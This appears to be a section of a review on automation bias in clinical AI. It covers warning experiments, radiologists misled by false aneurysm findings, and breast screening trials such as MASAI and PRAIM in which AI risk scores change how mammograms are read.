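Hospitals would not need to teach each clinician where a tool fails if a one-sentence warning worked. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it does in three experiments with people who were not clinicians. Participants judged whether dark or light cells were more common in invented tissue samples. They sorted 60 samples with suggestions from a simulated AI, then another 25 alone. The AI's errors all went in the same direction, and participants could see them if they looked.

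In the first experiment, some of the 175 university students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others read that it was right 80% of the time. Students who read about the errors were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and they copied the AI's bias less when they later worked alone. An interface could therefore show "20% risk of error" instead of "80% confidence", although the students saw a single figure for the whole system, not a score for each case.

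In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors also reduced the bias that people carried over. In the third, Vicente and Matute added a group that worked without AI throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than this group. The carry-over test followed the assisted task, so the result may not apply to a clinician who read such a warning months ago and might have forgotten it.

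Evidence from aviation is similar. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, many students followed false alerts despite such advice, but every participant had received it, so the students might have done worse without it.

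### Experience and false alarms on brain scans

Clinical experience gives people a way to check an AI's advice that a course on AI does not. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, compared nine radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with a commercial AI that outlines suspected aneurysms. Half of the scans contained a false AI finding.

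The radiologists gave their own ratings for each section of artery, from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). Kim and colleagues do not mention a confidence score from the AI. They first showed the radiologists five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust. The table covers only the ten places where the AI was wrong, with 30 ratings for each level of experience.

| Readers | Rated "certainly absent" alone | Rated "certainly absent" with the false AI finding | Follow-up MRI recommended, alone | Follow-up MRI recommended, with AI |
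|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 residents with under a year of neuroradiology | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| 3 board-certified radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| 3 board-certified neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

The same people rated the same arteries with and without the AI, so this comparison measures the AI's effect more directly than the mammography comparison of right and wrong suggestions. In mammography, experience also weakened the effect but did not remove it. The fall from 63.3% to 23.3% reflects less certainty rather than fewer correct diagnoses, since a resident who moved from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" was still right. But the doubt led residents to recommend 12 more follow-up scans for aneurysms that did not exist.

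The AI also helped the residents most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this change was not statistically significant. The AI replaced their false negatives with false positives. That may be a good trade if a missed aneurysm bursts, but the harm from false positives depends on how many healthy people have the scan. About 2% of people have an aneurysm. If a tool finds 95% of those and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, it will produce 19 true alarms and 98 false ones for every 1,000 people scanned.

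With three readers at each level, one unusual resident could account for much of the difference. The scans were also chosen for what the AI had flagged, so they could reveal little about whether experience protects against omission errors. Many readers assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and more experience would not necessarily change that.

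### What "training completion" meant in the autism study

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The "training completion" variable records whether they had finished their medical training, not whether they had been trained in AI. None of them had any formal education in AI.

Eleven of the 21 clinicians had finished training. Each read four real children's records, and for two of them used software that underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a decision. A slider let them make the software stricter or more lenient, but the screen showed no probabilities. The clinicians worked online, could look things up, and had no reported time limit.

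| Medical training | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not finished | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Finished | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

The paper reports a significant interaction between training and the correctness of the advice (p = 0.031), but only ten decisions involved wrong advice. An exact test on those ten alone gives a p-value of about 0.08, even if it treats them as independent. Six of the ten concerned a child whose record included a sentence, left in by mistake, saying that the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not have autism. Two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion got the case right, compared with three of the six who did not see it.

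Overall, the clinicians were right in 57.1% of cases with the software and 66.7% without it, but the difference was not significant. They were about as confident when the software was wrong as when it was right. The paper recommends AI literacy training for clinicians, but the study did not test any.

### When experience leads clinicians to reject good advice

Several other studies have found that less experienced clinicians are easier to mislead. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The advanced residents in the breast imaging simulation by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues may have resisted misleading risk estimates because of their rotation in breast imaging rather than their seniority.

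Experience does not always make a measurable difference. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the gullet, wrong AI guidance led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly in 16.4% of cases, with no statistically significant difference for experts. A display can also matter as much as experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with manipulated AI output in which the rate of automation bias was 41.7% among the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% among the most experienced. Heatmaps showing what the AI had responded to lowered the rate among the least experienced to 20.0%.

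Experienced clinicians may also reject advice they should take. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* examined 499 cases in which a clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Professors switched to the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of their cases, compared with 84.0% for senior residents and 79.7% for junior residents. Across all three groups, clinicians who switched were right 95.9% of the time. When professors rejected the AI's advice, they were right in only 11 of 26 cases. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and warn that these pathologists may underuse accurate advice.

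Using decision support might teach clinicians when to follow its advice, which general experience does not guarantee. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, undertreatment after a deferral rose less among clinicians who had used such software before, but these clinicians had undertreated more to begin with.

### Preparation under time limits

The trial by Qazi and colleagues is the clearest example of AI-trained clinicians working to a deadline. Both groups had 75 minutes, so the trial cannot show whether the course would help more or less if clinicians had less time. Clinicians can more easily keep checking every recommendation when they have 12 minutes per case than when they have ten seconds, as the pathologists did for half of their images. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, even though they were already experts in the task.

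The radiologists looking for aneurysms set their own pace, and all three groups read faster with the AI. The residents saved 64 seconds per scan (28%). The neuroradiologists saved 36 seconds (23%) without becoming more suspicious of the false findings. They still spent nearly two minutes on each scan, long enough to look at the artery and decide for themselves.

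## AI risk scores in routine breast screening

In nearly all the experiments so far, the clinicians' decisions did not affect any patient's care. In some breast screening programmes, however, an AI score now affects patients and may determine how many radiologists look at a woman's mammogram. European programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists assess every examination. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to double reading without AI or to a procedure organised around an AI risk score. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, and *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts from the screening.

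| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a screening finds nothing and before the next one. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore ruled out a 20% increase, the safety limit its designers had set, but did not show that AI reduces these cancers.

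The gain in sensitivity was significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338/420 with AI and 262/355 without. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, many of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected for at least two years without AI. Finding them early may well help those women, and 53 of the 76 were invasive. But some might never have caused harm, and the rise in sensitivity doesn't mean that AI reduced dangerous missed cancers by a similar proportion.

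### From a score to one radiologist or two

The software, a commercial product called Transpara, gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each whole number. A 10 means that the mammogram is among the most suspicious, not that the woman certainly has cancer. The procedure in the AI group went as follows:

1. Transpara scored the examination. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.
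2. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The most suspicious 1% also carried a special flag.
3. The radiologist saw the score in the worklist and on the screen with the images, and so knew it before starting to read.
4. After reading the images, the radiologist switched on the AI's marks, which outlined suspicious spots and gave each its own score. Only examinations scored 8 or higher had marks.
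5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for further tests or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

When two radiologists read an examination, the second could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in that region. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so most women had a single reading, which cut the number of readings by 44%.

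Sixteen breast radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience, read the examinations. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. No group had readings allocated in the same way but with the scores hidden. The radiologists had no time limit beyond the ordinary pace of screening.

The scores tracked cancer closely. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, gives the number of cancers found at each risk level.

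| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Top 1%, also counted under 10 | 490 | 136 | 277.6 |

These figures make the score look slightly better than it is, because they include only cancers that radiologists found while knowing the score. A cancer that a radiologist overlooked at a score of 3 doesn't appear in the table. The figures also suggest that the low-risk list must be monotonous to read. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read low-risk mammograms for about 100 hours for each cancer found.

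### A bias that the designers wanted

In some screening designs, radiologists don't see the AI's output until a final meeting, to limit automation bias. Lång and colleagues showed it to them earlier, hoping to exploit the bias. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women from a list in which they knew cancer was rare, and to miss fewer cases in one where they knew it was common. The risk of deliberately trying to shift errors in this way is that radiologists who more readily clear women with low scores will also clear more of those who have cancer.

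Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks did not seem to introduce harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. That rate can reveal commission errors, such as recalling a healthy woman because of a high score, but not omission errors, such as clearing a woman with cancer because of a low one. Commission errors could also have increased at a score of 10 without changing the overall rate, if they fell by the same number at lower scores.

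The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with scores in the top 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms, so they didn't follow high scores blindly. Hernström and colleagues present this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists, since it kept false positives low. In the interim data, 72% of the recalled women in the top 1% had cancer, so it would be worth knowing what happened to those who weren't recalled.

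Radiologists' reliance on the AI may have changed during the trial. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than double reading among the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Subtracting the earlier counts from the totals gives 94 cancers with AI and 59 with double reading among the last 26,000 or so women, or about 57% more with AI. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the tool and trusted it more after seeing its flagged cases confirmed. The jump from 20% to 57% could be chance (p is about 0.16 by a rough calculation). Growing trust would also have a downside, as in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study, where radiologists rejected fewer of an AI's findings over time.

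### Normal tags and late alerts in Germany

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites. At least one of each woman's two radiologists used the AI in 260,739 cases, and neither did in the other 201,079. The 119 radiologists read the mammograms as part of their ordinary work. The software came from the company Vara, and some of its staff took part in the study.

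Vara's software calculates a score from 0 to 1 but shows radiologists only its confident conclusions. It tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, an alert called the safety net appeared only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious. The alert marked a place in the image and displayed a prompt to reconsider. The remaining examinations, about 42%, got neither the tag nor the alert, which resembles selective prediction.

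The alert therefore came too late to bias the first reading, though the normal tag could still do so. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tag may exploit automation bias by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, so the software changed how radiologists divided their time and attention but not the number of readings.

After adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, not a significant difference. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers alone, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not significant.

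Radiologists rejected slightly more than half of the alerts the software showed them (1,156 of 2,233). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be too strong, because each woman had a second radiologist who might have found the cancer. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also right.

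They overrode normal tags much less often. Of the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, 8,032 (5.2%) still went to a consensus meeting, 1,905 led to a recall and 20 to a cancer diagnosis.

| AI label | Median reading time |
|---|---|
| Normal | 16 seconds |
| No label | 30 seconds |
| Safety net | 99 seconds |

The images themselves may explain the difference in reading times, as in the breast ultrasound experiment, and the study could measure times only in the AI viewer. The times therefore do not show that the normal tag halved the reading time.

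### When radiologists choose their own cases

Radiologists in PRAIM could decide for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and because annotations from different programs were awkward to combine in a consensus meeting.

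The two groups were therefore not comparable. The AI tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag in the worklist before switching, so they were not working entirely without AI.

Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan once they learned of this. For each examination they estimated e, the probability that it would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They then used a method called overlap weighting:

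weight of an AI-group examination = 1 − e

weight of a control-group examination = e

Suppose two radiologists use the AI for 90 of every 100 normal-tagged examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 a weight of 0.9, so each group counts as 9 examinations. If another pair uses the AI for 50 out of 100, each group counts as 25. The method balances the groups and gives the most weight to radiologists who used both programs often.

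Before this adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the control group. After it, the AI group's rate was slightly lower than the control group's. The adjustment also increased the AI group's gain in detection, which in the raw figures was 6.4 per 1,000 against 6.0 in the control group.

The result held in several alternative analyses. In one, the researchers replaced the AI with a placebo that should have had no effect and found a difference of 0.8%. That is reassuring, but the confidence interval runs from 9.9% lower to 11.6% higher, so the check could have missed a fairly large bias. The weighting also treats alike all examinations without a normal tag. Among those, the safety net was triggered in 3.7% of the AI group's examinations and 3.3% of the control group's, so a slightly more suspicious mix of cases in the AI group may account for a little of the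 gain. A randomised trial such as MASAI avoids these problems.

### Three effects in one result

An AI score can change screening in three ways. The AI may find cancers that radiologists overlook. The score may redistribute readings, so that two radiologists read some women's images and only one reads others, or shift radiologists' time from easy images to hard ones. Seeing the score may also change how a radiologist judges the same image. MASAI and PRAIM compare the combined effect with ordinary double reading, so their results can't show how much each effect contributed.

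Other screening studies combine the effects differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study read without seeing the AI's result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, also covers AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. In a paired trial led by Elías-Cabot, which included 31,301 women, the AI strategy left low-risk examinations unread.

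| Study | How the AI changed the readings | What radiologists saw of the AI's output | Cancers found, compared with usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist instead of two for scores 1 to 9 | Score, with marks for 8 to 10 | 29% more |
| PRAIM | Still two radiologists | Normal tag, late alert or nothing | 17.6% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI in place of one of two radiologists | Nothing at first reading | 4% more |
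| AI-STREAM | Still one radiologist | AI support | 13.8% more |
| Elías-Cabot | No radiologist for low-risk examinations | AI support on the rest | 15.2% more |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different software, cut-offs and populations. The systematic review pools three of them but advises against using the result, because the studies addressed different questions. Redistribution can also change who does the reading. In a Danish programme described in AuntMinnie's *AI reduces breast radiologist workload, false-positive cases*, only senior radiologists read the examinations that the AI rated as likely normal. False positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the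 median gap between screenings had grown from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers more time to become visible.

According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the ScreenTrustCAD researchers suggest that radiologists relied less on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague, and may have recalled too few of the women whom only the AI had flagged. That would be under-reliance, consistent with the many alerts that radiologists rejected in PRAIM.

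To isolate how seeing the score affects radiologists' judgments, a trial would have to randomise examinations with the same score to one or two radiologists, and separately randomise whether the radiologists see the score. It could then compare judgments made when the score was shown and when it was hidden, among examinations read by the same number of radiologists.

### How more cancers could be missed at low scores

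A screening programme can find more cancers overall and still miss more of those with low AI scores. This can happen if radiologists look harder at high-score examinations and less hard at the others. In a hypothetical group of women with 500 cancers, 50 of which have low scores, extra detections among the other 450 could outnumber extra misses among the 50.

| Cancers | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
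|---|---|---|
| 50 with low scores | 20 | 30 |
| 450 with high scores | 135 | 99 |
| All 500 | 155 | 129 |

Sensitivity rises from 69% to about 74%, but misses at low AI scores increase by half. Most women with cancer are better off, but those whose tumours the AI fails to detect are worse off, and the programme's headline figures would not show this harm.

PRAIM contains a hint of this pattern. Among examinations that the AI tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (about 23 per 100,000). At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers in the AI group, 16 more than they did. Even if the tag caused them to miss all 16, that is far fewer than the 204 cancers they found after accepting the AI's alerts.

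This hint is weak, though, because the figures are unadjusted and the difference is barely significant. A radiologist who saw something odd in a normal-tagged image might also have switched to the usual software to report it, which would have moved any cancer found to the control group. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1.2% of these women, against 1.1% in the control group, so they were not simply accepting the normal tag.

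Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. This supports the AI's accuracy, but the calculation includes only cancers that somebody found at screening. Low scores may be most misleading for the cancers that everybody missed. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of a sample enriched with cancers, only 1.6% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening had AI scores of 1 to 5, compared with 24.3% of interval cancers.

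### Data that would reveal the missed cancers

The most useful figures would be the number of interval cancers at each AI score, with and without AI support. A count from the AI group alone would not show whether AI support contributed to the misses, because low-score cancers may be hard for anyone to see. The software did not score the control group's mammograms during MASAI, but Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that Lång's team is now running the same AI on them to test whether using it reduced false positives at low scores and false negatives at high scores. The same data could also show whether false negatives increased at low scores.

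Radiologists could then re-examine the earlier mammograms to separate cancers that someone should have seen from those that were invisible. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* did this for 46 interval cancers from three-dimensional mammography and matched them to AI scores. The reviewers classed 17% as false negatives, 41% as true negatives and the rest as showing only minimal signs. If visible cancers with low scores were more common among women screened with AI, that would point to radiologists trusting the score too much or to the loss of the second reading.

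The paired design of the Elías-Cabot trial allows a more direct count of missed cancers, because radiologists also read every mammogram in the usual way. Any cancer they found in an examination that the AI strategy left unread is a known miss. But because no radiologist read low-risk examinations in the AI strategy, the trial cannot show how a low score affects a radiologist's reading.

Even MASAI will have too few low-score cancers for a reliable comparison. At the interim rate of 0.2 per 1,000, the AI group would have had about eight screen-detected cancers with scores of 1 to 7 in the whole trial. If the control group had 16, the difference could still easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).
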